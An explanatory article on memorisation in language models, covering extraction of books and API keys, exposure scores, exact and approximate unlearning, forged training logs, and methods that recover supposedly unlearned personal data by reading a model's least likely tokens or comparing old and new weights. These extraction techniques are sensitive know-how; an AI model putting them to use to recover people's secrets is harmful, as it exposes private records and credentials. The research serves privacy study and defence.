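Extraction means getting a model to output a training example that it has memorised in its weights. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test. The tester takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50, and counts the example as extracted if the model continues with exactly the remaining 50.

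This test can miss text that a model has memorized almost perfectly. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found that Llama 2, an older open model, had a 0.07% chance of reproducing a passage from Virginia Woolf's *Orlando* exactly. It had a 41% chance of producing a version within five small edits, and the differences were in punctuation. Five wrong characters make an access key useless to a thief, or at least leave a lot of guessing, but a misplaced comma doesn't stop anyone from understanding a diagnosis. Exact-match tests therefore probably understate the risk more for personal records than for credentials.

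### Measuring a partial memory

A model can also retain enough of a secret to help somebody guess it, even if it never writes the secret out. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced a measure of this in *The Secret Sharer*. Like Dragos, they planted canaries, but in training data instead of prompts. They then checked how the trained model ranked each canary among all the secrets they could have planted.

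Suppose the planted text is "the access code is" followed by six random digits, so there are a million possible codes. The tester computes how probable the model considers each code, sorts them from most to least probable, and looks up the position of the true one. If R is the set of possible codes, the score is:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

Carlini and colleagues call this score exposure. If the true code ranks first among a million candidates, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits, the highest possible score for a list of that size. A code in 1,000th place scores about 10 bits. One in the middle of the list scores 1 bit, which is typical for a code that was never in the training data. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses someone needs to reach the true code by working down the list from the top.

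A model may not write out a secret when prompted, even if it gives that secret the highest score. In one of the 2018 experiments, the planted number 281265017 ranked first among a billion candidates, but the model's most probable next digit after "The random number is" was 0. Choosing the most probable digit each time would therefore have failed at the first digit, although sorting all the candidates by score would have revealed the number.

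There are too many possible access keys to rank them all, so testers compare the true key with a sample of decoys. If the true key ranks first, that shows only that it ranked above the decoys in the sample. A thief with no list of candidate keys has to get the model to output the key.

### Why some secrets stick

A model in training can predict much of ordinary prose from general knowledge, since many sentences have similar endings. No general pattern helps to predict a random key, so the model can only get better at predicting it by storing it. A key that appears once causes one small adjustment to the weights, which the adjustments for billions of other passages can then overwrite. Each further copy of the key pushes the weights in the same direction again.

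Repetition is the best-established cause of memorisation, and removing duplicates from the training data reduces it, according to the survey of earlier work in *FictionalQA* (2025). But removing duplicate documents wouldn't necessarily help with the key that appeared on 1,871 subdomains, because the pages around it may all differ. Developers can also filter out keys before training or use differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one example.

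In a controlled test, *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights on either 100 or 500 billion tokens. The training data included planted texts, such as biographies and book passages, each repeated between 0 and 256 times. How strongly the models memorized a text depended on how common it was relative to the whole corpus, so the same number of copies had less effect in the models trained on 500 billion tokens. Commercial corpora are much larger, and Llama 3's had 15 trillion tokens. If only relative frequency mattered, a secret would need 150 copies there to match a single copy among 100 billion tokens.

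But commercial models also tend to be larger, which makes memorisation more likely. Wei and colleagues' 8-billion-weight model memorised texts after fewer repetitions than the smaller one, presumably because more weights can store more details that are useful only once. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) likewise found more verbatim memorisation in a Llama model with 3 billion weights than in one with 1 billion.

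Longer prompts make stored text easier to retrieve. Thousands of programs contain a line that begins "api_key =", so that line alone doesn't identify a particular key, but the 50 tokens before it may occur in only one program. When a biography appeared 16 times in 100 billion tokens, Wei and colleagues could infer a missing personal detail from the larger model with nearly 100% accuracy if the prompt contained most of the other details. They did much worse when the prompt gave only the person's name. Someone who already has most of the developer's script therefore has the best chance of extracting the database key from a model.

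Models can also memorize details from copies that are worded differently. Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrased biographies and could still retrieve the personal details. At high repetition, their larger model recalled the details better when given only the name if it had been trained on paraphrases rather than exact copies. This matters for the customer's medical record because a diagnosis might be worded differently in a letter, an insurance claim and a support-group post, whereas the database key has only one form.

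### A secret that appears once

A random string that occurs once in a huge corpus usually leaves no measurable trace. Carlini and colleagues tested this by planting one in the training data for Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails. They found no sign of memorisation when the string appeared about once in a billion word sequences, and they couldn't extract it even after 10,000 insertions. But their English–Vietnamese translation model learned from only 100,000 sentence pairs. One insertion made the planted number 1,000 times more likely than chance, and after four the model had memorised it completely.

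Similar effects occur in recent models during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text, on 10,000 examples. Some examples contained a canary, a random code such as PRJ-TQW7-2KMP. After one appearance, the median score was 4.11 bits, which puts the true code at about 1,160th place among 20,000 candidates. When the researchers added other canaries that appeared 8 or 16 times, the same codes rose to about 157th place, although each still appeared only once. After two appearances, the median code ranked first with the frequent canaries present and about 20th without them.

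It isn't clear why the other canaries had this effect, though the model may have learned from them to store codes of this form. Wei and colleagues found little interference between different kinds of planted text, but Schwarzschild and colleagues' canaries all had the same format, as do the thousands of real keys in a code dataset. The kind of secret also matters: *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that leakage varied with how the planted strings were made.

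When a secret appears in training also affects how well the model retains it. Wei and colleagues' smaller models forgot texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training and retained more than usual from the last quarter. Schwarzschild and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, when they kept the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) constant. Codes that appeared eight times had a median score of 3.68 bits if they came early in training and the maximum of 13.29 if they came late. When the learning rate shrank during training, as it often does in practice, the pattern reversed, and late codes scored only 1.32 bits. A late secret has less time to fade, but if the learning rate has shrunk, it may also have changed the model less.

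### When the model can copy instead of remember

Chatbot fine-tuning typically trains the model to produce the assistant's reply from the user's message. Schwarzschild and colleagues compared two versions of this training. In one, the user's message contained the secret code that the reply had to repeat. In the other, they blacked out the code in the message but left it in the reply. They then tested both versions with the code hidden.

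| Model | Median score when the message showed the code | Median score when the message hid the code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Below 1.2 bits after 64 appearances | 13.29 bits, the maximum, by 16 appearances |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.39 bits after 128 appearances | 14.29 bits, the maximum, by 4 appearances |

When the message contained the code, the models learned to copy whatever code was there and didn't need to memorise any particular one. With the code blacked out, they could produce the right reply only by memorising it. This is mildly good news for the developer, because if the assistant's reply repeated the script with the database key, fine-tuning on the conversation would mostly teach the model to copy keys from scripts, not to memorise that key.

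It also suggests that incomplete cleaning could make memorisation worse. A provider that removed the key from the developer's message but missed it in the reply would recreate the condition that produced strong memorisation. The reassuring result also may not carry over to pre-training, the first and largest stage, because the model normally learns to predict all of the text there, including the first place where a key appears.

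### Extracting credentials from code models

Code models can reproduce real credentials. In *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024) took short excerpts from 1,200 real program files, each cut off after the first few characters of a secret, and had five open code models complete them. The models produced 1,076 real secrets. After an uncertain start, a model usually became very confident about each further piece of a memorised key, while its confidence in an invented key stayed erratic.

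Users of commercial models often can't see these probabilities. In *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested what an attacker could do with only a model's written answers. They created 100 keys for each of five services and fine-tuned three open models on short programs containing the keys. They then trained another model to imitate a fine-tuned model's answers, and searched the imitating model for keys.

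On average, this method recovered 34 to 49 of each service's 100 keys, depending on the model, compared with 28 to 44 for the simplest attack, which took each model's most likely answer. The method found 56 to 65 of the Google keys but only 6 to 17 of the OpenAI keys. Most of the plausible candidates were fake. With prompts close to the original programs, about 24% of the candidate Google keys and about 2% of the candidate OpenAI keys were real. A thief could find the real ones by trying to log in with each candidate, as Truffle did.

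These rates don't apply to ordinary training, because keys made up a far larger share of this small dataset than of any web crawl. Zhao and colleagues therefore also gave one code prompt to three deployed models. They obtained two DeepSeek keys and a Google key from Qwen3-27B, one DeepSeek key from GPT-Codex 5.3 and two from Claude Haiku 4.5. Each matched a key on GitHub. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not check whether the keys still worked.

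A long random string is very unlikely to match by coincidence, so the six matching keys are good evidence that commercial models memorise some credentials. But six are too few to estimate a rate, and because all of them were already public, the test can't show whether a model would reveal a key that leaked once in a private chat.

Keys may be among the harder kinds of sensitive data to extract. In *Understanding Privacy Risks in Code Models Through Training Dynamics*, Yang, Velasco and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned code models on 9,000 real files containing six types of sensitive data. IP addresses leaked most easily, while keys and passwords, which were harder for the models to learn, leaked less often.

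Famous books are at the other extreme, since many copies of them exist online. Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 and extracted 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and GPT-4.1 were 76.8%, 70.3% and 4.0%. Most of their experiments with other copyrighted books yielded 10% or less. Results for a bestseller are a poor guide to what would happen with a database key, but they show that a commercial model's safeguards can fail to stop it from reproducing memorised text.

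Failed extraction is weaker evidence than successful extraction, because a better prompt might have worked. Tests with planted secrets, called canaries, can also mislead. In one of Schwarzschild and colleagues' experiments, codes that appeared twice left no measurable trace when every canary appeared twice, but left a clear one when other canaries appeared more often. A provider that plants a few canaries and finds no trace of them has therefore learned little about whether its model memorized the real keys in its data.

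### Checkpoints, descendants and distilled models

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies others have downloaded. Some developers also publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* used checkpoints from the open model OLMo-2 13B and found that memorization was strongly biased towards recently seen data. A checkpoint saved shortly after a secret appeared in training may therefore contain it even if the final model has lost it.

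When other people fine-tune a published model, the new model starts with the original's weights, including whatever they have memorised. Further training may weaken a memory without reliably removing it. The commercial models that reproduced Harry Potter did so even though they had presumably gone through a good deal of training after pre-training, including training to refuse certain requests.

Distillation, which trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", passes on much less memorised text. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, compared a distilled student with an ordinary model of the same size, fine-tuned without a teacher on the same million texts. The student memorised 0.07% of the texts, the ordinary model 0.17% and the teacher 0.33%. Of the 1,955 texts that the teacher memorised and the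 ordinary model did not, the student memorised only 18. The texts the student memorised were mostly repetitive and easy to compress, unlike a random key.

How much memorised data a student inherits depends on the method of distillation, though. In this experiment the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Students that learned instead from text generated by the teacher inherited 2.7 times as many of the examples that only the teacher had memorised. If that text contains a memorised key, the key is also back in a dataset, where anyone with access can search for it.

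Borkar and colleagues trained their student models on the same texts as the teacher, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when someone first removes a secret from the student's data. *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) examined that case using random data, which has no pattern to generalise from. Students that learned from the teacher's probabilities could predict some, and in some settings all, of the memorised answers for examples they had never received. These datasets were artificial, and a typical chatbot's student probably wouldn't recover a database key this way. But a company that distils someone else's model can't rule it out by searching its own training data, because the student could learn a key that isn't there.

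## Can data be removed exactly from a trained model?

A company that finds the developer's script in its training data could retrain its model without the script, at great expense. Researchers studying exact removal look for ways to get an equivalent model with less work.

### Why a training example has no address

Training changes the weights in many small steps. At each step, the program takes a small batch of examples and moves the weights slightly in the direction that improves the model's predictions for that batch:

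$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \nabla L(w_t; x_i)$$

$w_t$ stands for the weights before the step, $b$ for the number of examples in the batch, and $\eta$ for the learning rate. The term $\nabla L(w_t; x_i)$ is the direction in which the model's error on example $x_i$ grows fastest, so subtracting it moves the weights the opposite way. The term depends on $w_t$, which depends on every earlier batch.

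A company could record each update and later subtract the ones that involved the script. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) describe this method, called amnesiac machine learning, in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. A toy model with a single weight shows why the result isn't exact. Suppose the weight starts at 0 and each step moves it halfway towards the next example. Training on 4 and then 10 moves it to 2 and then to 6. Subtracting the first move leaves 4, but training on the 10 alone would have given 5. The second move was shorter because the first had already brought the weight closer to 10. In the same way, the developer's script would have slightly changed every update that came after it.

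### Retraining as the standard

Training also involves chance, since the program usually starts from random weights and shuffles the data. Two runs on the same data therefore produce different weights, so there is no single retrained model that an unlearned model must match. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) instead defines unlearning as exact if it produces each possible model with the same probability as training without the forget set, the data that the company wants to remove. Retraining from scratch without the forget set automatically meets this definition.

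Some simple models allow exact removal with much less computation than retraining. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) credits Cao and Yang with the first proposal, in 2015, which was to put a layer of sums between the data and the learning algorithm. A basic spam filter, for example, may need only counts of how often each word occurs in spam and in ordinary mail. To remove one email, the program subtracts its words from those counts and recalculates the filter. This works because the filter's designer knows in advance which sums it needs. A neural network, the kind of model behind AI assistants, needs different sums at each training step, depending on its current weights. Bourtoule and colleagues note that for such models, Cao and Yang's method can drift arbitrarily far from the correct result unless training takes only a few steps.

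### Splitting the data into shards

Bourtoule and colleagues' own method limits how far an example's influence can spread. They call it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

1. The company divides its training data at random into shards, say 20, with each example in only one shard.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and the models share nothing during training.
3. It feeds each model its shard in slices, and saves the weights before adding each new slice.
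4. To answer a question, it runs all 20 models and combines their answers, for example by majority vote.

To remove the script, the company finds its shard, goes back to the weights saved before training reached the script's slice, and retrains that one model from there without the script. The other 19 models have never processed the script. According to Liu, the algorithm itself is the proof that the data has been removed.

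With 20 equal shards, one deletion means retraining at most 5% of the system. Slicing saves up to a third of that on average. The advantage shrinks quickly as requests accumulate, because a shard needs retraining if even one deletion falls in it. If $K$ deletions fall at random among $S$ shards, the expected number of affected shards is:

$$S\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{S}\right)^{K}\right)$$

With 50 deletions and 20 shards, the company has to retrain about 20 × (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), or 18.5, shards, which is 92% of the system. Handling the requests one at a time would take 50 × 5%, or two and a half times the computation of training the whole system. The company therefore has a reason to collect requests and process them together, but the data stays in the working model until it does.

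Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time once the number of deletion requests exceeds about three times the number of shards. They consider this acceptable because, in practice, people ask to delete only about one item in a million. But at that rate, a dataset of a billion documents would receive about 1,000 requests, almost certainly enough to affect all 20 shards. The saving depends on the number of requests, not their share of the data.

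Repeated secrets cause the same difficulty. Removing one key that appears in 50 random places takes as much retraining as removing 50 different keys. Models mostly memorise what they see repeatedly, so sharding helps least with the secrets that most need removing. A company can reduce the amount of retraining by grouping data that people are likely to withdraw, as Bourtoule and colleagues suggest. It could, for instance, keep all user chats in one shard.

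Sharding can also make a model less accurate, because each part learns from less data. Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each. On a dataset of shopping records, it handled eight deletions 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder task with 1,000 picture categories, it handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast. The share of pictures whose correct category was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points.

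A sharded language model would probably be a poor product. The provider would have to run 20 models for every reply, each trained on a twentieth of the text. Using more shards reduces the retraining needed for each deletion but leaves more models to train and maintain. According to the survey *SoK* (2026), this trade-off limits the method as models and datasets grow. Another survey, *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), concludes that even partial retraining takes too much computation to be practical for models with billions of weights.

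The guarantee also covers only people whose deletion requests don't depend on the published model, as *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows. Someone who asks for deletion after seeing their own address in a chatbot's reply isn't covered. Such requests can depend on how the data was randomly split into shards, and then the split of the remaining data is no longer purely random. The paper gives a modified method, with shards drawn independently of one another, that covers these requests too.

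### Certified removal

A less strict standard accepts a model that is almost impossible to tell apart from a retrained one. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, define it as follows:

$$e^{-\epsilon} \le \frac{P\big(M(A(D), D, x) \in T\big)}{P\big(A(D \setminus x) \in T\big)} \le e^{\epsilon}$$

$D$ is the training data, $x$ is the example to remove, and $D \setminus x$ is the data without it. $A$ is the training procedure, so $A(D)$ is the original model, and $M$ is the removal procedure applied to it. $T$ is any set of models, and $P$ is the probability that the resulting model is in $T$. The condition must hold for every $D$, $x$ and $T$. If ε is 0, removal is exact. If ε is 0.1, no outcome can be more than about 11% more likely after removal than after retraining. A looser version allows the bound to fail with a small probability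 δ.

Weights close to those of a retrained model can still reveal information about the removed data. Suppose a word occurs only in the developer's script, and a model trained without the script would give that word a weight of exactly zero. Even a weight of 0.001 would reveal that the word had been in the training data. Guo and colleagues hide such traces by adding a random term to the training objective.

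One removal procedure works for linear models, which multiply each feature of the input by a weight and add up the results. The training error must be convex, which roughly means its graph is shaped like a single bowl, and training finds the lowest point. Removing an example moves that point slightly. The procedure estimates the new position from the bowl's slope and curvature, and moves the weights there in one step. Each estimate is slightly off, and the errors add up over many removals. When they exceed a preset limit, the company has to retrain the model.

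In one test on photographs of different scenes, the classifier could handle more than 10,000 removals before it needed retraining. Each removal took about half a second, compared with two minutes for retraining. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%.

Large language models fall outside this guarantee because their training error has many low points. Without the deleted example, training might have ended at a different low point, and a small adjustment to the current weights can't rule that out. The calculation would also be impractical because it uses a table of curvatures with one entry for every pair of weights. A model with a billion weights would need a billion billion entries.

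Guo and colleagues used a language model, RoBERTa, in an experiment with film reviews, but only to convert the reviews into numbers. The guarantee covered the small linear classifier that used those numbers, not the text RoBERTa was trained on. Some later work gives formal guarantees for neural networks under other assumptions.

### Recent attempts with language models

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) removes examples by replaying the training. The original run must log the examples, random seed and learning rate for every small batch, and periodically save the full state of training. When a deletion request arrives, the program returns to the last state saved before the first example to be removed. It then repeats the rest of the training with an empty placeholder for each removed example.

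For models with up to 2.8 billion weights, the result matched, bit for bit, that of a separate run with the same placeholders. The two runs shared much of their code, so an error in that code could have affected both. Abdullah X also tried closing the gaps and regrouping the remaining examples, which gave different weights. "The model trained without this data" can therefore refer to several models, and an exact method has to specify which one it reproduces.

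Replay is exact but often slow. Removing a random 5% of the examples from the largest model took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. If $m$ examples are scattered at random through a single pass over the data, the expected share of training to repeat is about $m/(m+1)$. Removing one example therefore requires repeating half of the training on average, and removing 20 requires repeating 95%. Less training has to be repeated when the examples appear near the end. In a smaller model, removing a group of late examples required repeating only 41% of the steps.

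Nobody can apply this method to an existing model unless its developer kept the necessary records. The tests also ran on one processor at a time. They covered only further training of pre-trained models, so the method could not have removed anything those models had learned in pre-training.

Other systems reduce the computation needed for removal by keeping private data out of the main model's weights. Abdullah X describes S3T, which confines different parts of the data to separate small add-ons, and LMEraser, which does something similar with adjustable prompts. A third approach puts the examples into the model's context instead of training on them, so removing one only means leaving it out of the next prompt. If the developer's employer had trained an add-on for its own assistant on support chats, it could retrain that add-on with fairly little computation. This wouldn't help if the provider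 had trained the base model on the script.

For base models, Liu suggests collecting deletion requests and leaving the data out of the next scheduled retraining. Providers regularly train new models anyway, so this may add little to their costs. But someone who requests deletion might have to wait a year, and the old model could remain in use meanwhile.

### What exact removal leaves behind

Even perfect retraining removes only the examples on the company's list. Liu notes that finding what to remove can be a lot of work, such as finding every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion tokens. If a search misses a letter that paraphrases the customer's medical record, the new model may still output the diagnosis, even though the company can truthfully say that it has removed the record exactly.

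Old versions of the model are also unaffected, including downloaded copies and any backups the company has. SISA itself can produce up to 1,000 saved sets of weights with 20 shards of 50 slices each. The company has to find and delete every set it saved after training on the script.

Someone who has kept an old version can use the new one to find out what the company removed. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, developed an attack that compares the probabilities the two models give to each possible next token:

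$$\log q = \log p_{\text{new}} + w\,(\log p_{\text{old}} - \log p_{\text{new}})$$

The attacker picks the token with the highest score $q$ among those that are reasonably likely under the old model. The number $w$ is greater than 1 and sets how much the difference between the models counts. Suppose both models give "eczema" a 30% chance of coming next in a medical note, while "psoriasis" falls from 20% in the old model to 5% in the new one. Using the old model alone, the attacker would pick eczema. With $w$ set to 2, eczema scores 0.3 and psoriasis scores 0.8, because its probability fell when the company removed the record.

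Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on a dataset, then started again from the same base model and fine-tuned it without some of the texts. An attacker who knew the beginning of each removed text, typically the first half, tried to reproduce the rest. The table gives the share of removed texts that each approach reproduced exactly. The first three rows are for Phi-1.5, a small open model.

| Removed texts | New model only | Old model only | Both models |
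|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| Biographies of invented authors | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Biology papers | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Invented medical records | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

Retraining protected the removed data from people who had only the new model, but it left the data more exposed to anyone who also had the old model than if the company had removed nothing. The effect was smaller in Llama 2 7B, a larger model that had already memorised more. Its rate for news articles rose from 38.4% to 43.8%.

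The attack requires the weights or detailed token probabilities of both models, which users of most chatbots can't get. That access is realistic for open models, because people routinely keep old versions. The models tested had gone through small datasets two or three times, so these rates don't apply to a record that appears once in pre-training. Wu and colleagues added ten times as much unrelated text as they had removed, but this hardly reduced the leak. Adding random noise to the training reduced it more but made the model much less useful.

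### Proving that a company has retrained

The customer whose record was in the script might want proof that the company has removed it. Thudi and colleagues argue that the weights can't provide this, because training on different datasets can produce the same weights. They compare a model to a Lego castle built with friends' bricks. If two friends lent identical bricks and only one is in the castle, the builder can return the spare to whichever friend asks, because nobody can tell from the castle whose brick it contains.

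A dishonest company could fake even a log of the training, which seems more convincing. The log contains the saved weights and the batch used at each step, so an auditor can repeat a step and check that it leads to the next saved weights, within a small tolerance for differences between computers. But each step uses only the average effect of a batch, and another batch may have nearly the same average. The company could keep its model and, in the log, replace every batch that contained the medical record with a similar one that didn't. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They tried it on a small model that recognizes handwritten digits, by drawing many random batches and choosing the best match. With batches of 1,000 images, the weights after a forged step differed from the real ones by only about a millionth.

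An error of a millionth may still be large enough to expose a forgery. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the results differ when a training step is honestly repeated. Known forging methods often produced errors several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor with a suitably strict tolerance would catch them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds a theoretical bound under which the set of successful forgeries shrinks rapidly as the tolerance becomes stricter. Forging therefore looks harder in practice than Thudi and colleagues' experiment suggested, although a better method could change that. Their point about the weights still holds, because an auditor can catch a forgery only by checking a log.

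A useful record would have to start before training. The company could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its dataset, so that it couldn't swap examples later, and log every step. It would then need a way to show that the log is genuine. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of such methods, describes one that runs SISA inside protected hardware and another that produces a cryptographic proof of the unlearning. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove, without revealing the data, that it followed the procedure. It also adds defences against two known kinds of forging. Thudi and colleagues warn that proving the computation isn't enough, because a company could run it correctly on forged data. The auditor also needs to know where the data came from.

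A log of removed examples can retain information the company was supposed to delete. Abdullah X's log keeps the identifier of every removed example, so if the identifier is a patient's name, the log still shows that the patient's record was in the training data. Coded identifiers would reduce this risk.

According to *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026), replay and proof systems suit models whose developers planned for verification from the start. If the company trained its model without a log for verification, it can retrain without the customer's record, but the customer has to trust the company that the old model never used any other copy of it.

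## Do cheaper unlearning methods remove information or hide it?

Exact removal usually requires repeating much of the training, so most unlearning research on language models focuses on methods that need less computation. These methods, called approximate unlearning, adjust the trained model's weights until it no longer gives the unwanted answers. However, the weights can still contain the information after the model stops giving it.

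Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a definition that separates the two cases. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The true year is 1948. Now imagine that it had been 1949, and that the model had learned this and then unlearned it. If the weights after unlearning would come out the same either way, apart from the randomness of training, the information is gone. If they would differ predictably, somebody who knew what to look for could work out the year. In symbols, removal requires

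$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the weights after training, and $U$ the unlearning procedure. $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. No experiment can show that it is exactly zero, but a single successful recovery shows that it isn't.

### How the methods work

Most methods train the model a little further, on an objective with two terms:

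$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term falls as the model gets worse at reproducing the forget set, and the second falls as the model's behaviour on a sample of other data, the retain set, stays closer to what it should be. λ sets the balance between them. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a benchmark on which a model lost 18% of its usefulness after unlearning with a retain term and nearly all of it after unlearning without one.

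In the simplest method, gradient ascent, $L_{\text{forget}}$ is the average log-probability of the forget set. Minimising it makes the text less likely, which is the reverse of ordinary training. For the retain term, researchers either train normally on the retain set or penalise any change in the model's predictions on that set.

Preference-based methods borrow from the training that teaches chatbots which of two answers people prefer. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the forget set as a collection of bad answers:

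$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model now gives the unwanted answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before unlearning. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting. The loss flattens out once the answer has become much less likely than it was, whereas gradient ascent keeps lowering the answer's probability. A cruder related method trains the model to replace each unwanted answer with a phrase such as "I don't know".

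Other methods change the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token while producing an answer. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains the model so that text on the unwanted topic produces representations close to a fixed random vector, which leaves later layers with little information they can use.

Filters change a model's output without changing its weights. A provider can add a hidden instruction not to discuss a subject, insert examples with wrong answers into the context, or subtract a second model's scores from the first model's before choosing each word. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* that anyone who controls the software can switch off such a filter and restore the original model.

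Some filters don't even hide information well. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) scored models on how closely they resembled one never trained on the forgotten data, with 1 as the best score. A method that put wrong answers into the context scored 0.405 when the model had to forget two invented authors, and 0.006 when it had to forget twenty.

*SoK* classifies gradient ascent and NPO as methods meant to remove information, and refusal training, RMU and filters as methods meant only to suppress it. The survey also notes growing evidence that the methods meant for removal behave like suppression methods.

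### Four hundred invented people

Hu and colleagues tested this on the kind of data people most want deleted. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. They fine-tuned two open models, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B, to memorise these facts from 6,400 question-and-answer pairs, with four versions of every question. Then they unlearned one kind of fact at a time, for 20 people when it was birth years or blood types and for five when it was postcodes or insurance numbers. They tried five methods: gradient ascent, two versions of it with a retain term, NPO, and training the model to say it doesn't know.

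The three gradient-ascent methods left the insurance number of the invented Emma Brown recoverable, although they seemed to work. When asked for the number, one unlearned model wrote a long row of 3s. The researchers then supplied the start of the answer, "Emma Brown's social insurance number is", allowed only digits, and at each step took the digit that the model rated least likely. This produced her number, 185061322, for all three methods.

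In the most striking case, a gradient-ascent model with a retain term got every postcode wrong when asked normally, but reading its least likely digits and letters recovered nearly 97% of the forgotten postcodes. That score counts matching characters and covers only five people, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The comparison with a retrained model is more convincing. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B again without the forget set and applied the same reversed reading, which did not change its errors on postcodes and insurance numbers. The recovered numbers must therefore have come from traces in the unlearned weights rather than from the format or the prompt.

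Refusal training left the answers near the top of the ranking. For this method, the researchers took the most likely digit or letter instead of the least likely. The table shows the average error, where 0% means every answer was right.

| Fact | DeepSeek-7B, asked normally | DeepSeek-7B, restricted to valid characters | Qwen3-8B, asked normally | Qwen3-8B, restricted to valid characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
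| Blood type | 85% | 10% | 85% | 40% |
| Year of birth | 82% | 3% | 57% | 8% |
| Postcode | 47% | 13% | 100% | 30% |
| Insurance number | 53% | 33% | 62% | 27% |

NPO did better. When the model was asked for a postcode, it answered J2M1N4 instead of the correct N5J2E7, which is wrong but looks like an ordinary guess. Restricting its output to valid characters helped only slightly. Hu and colleagues then had the model list its N most probable postcodes and measured how close the best one was to the correct postcode. For lists of ten or more, it was closer than the best of N random guesses, so some trace remained. But the researchers used the correct postcode to pick the best candidate. A thief, who wouldn't have it, could pick the best candidate only if the secret could be tested, as a password can.

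### Why the bottom of a ranking gives the answer away

When a model retrained without Emma Brown's number ranks the ten possible values of one digit, the true digit is equally likely to be in any place, so a thief who uses the ranking still guesses right only one time in ten. If unlearning has pushed the true digit to last place every time, a thief who knows this can identify it with certainty, just as if it were always ranked first. That thief needs only one try to get the whole number from the unlearned model, instead of facing a billion possibilities with the retrained model.

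A retrained model would give each digit a probability of about 10%. Gradient ascent can push the digit being unlearned far below that, because log-probability has no lower limit and the objective keeps improving as it falls. Hu and colleagues tracked one model during unlearning and found that the reversed reading got better as the model's ordinary answers got worse.

The shape of the NPO loss probably explains its partial resistance. Differentiating the loss shows that the push against an unwanted answer is proportional to

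$$\frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

This equals 1 at the start. With β set to 1, it drops to 0.18 once the answer is ten times less likely, and it keeps shrinking as the answer becomes less likely. The answer therefore tends to end up in the middle of the ranking, which is closer to where it would rank in a retrained model.

More aggressive unlearning can defeat the reversed reading, but it can also damage the model's other knowledge. When Hu and colleagues raised the learning rate far enough, one gradient-ascent model leaked nothing and got nearly every question about other people wrong.

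### Training the answers back

Deeb and Roger had earlier recovered unlearned facts by retraining a model on 628 of the facts it was supposed to have forgotten and testing it on 157 others. They chose facts that had little to do with one another, so learning some of them could not teach the rest. Any rise in accuracy on the 157 therefore had to come from information still in the weights. This plausibly works because unlearning trains the model to avoid answering such questions in general, and retraining reverses that.

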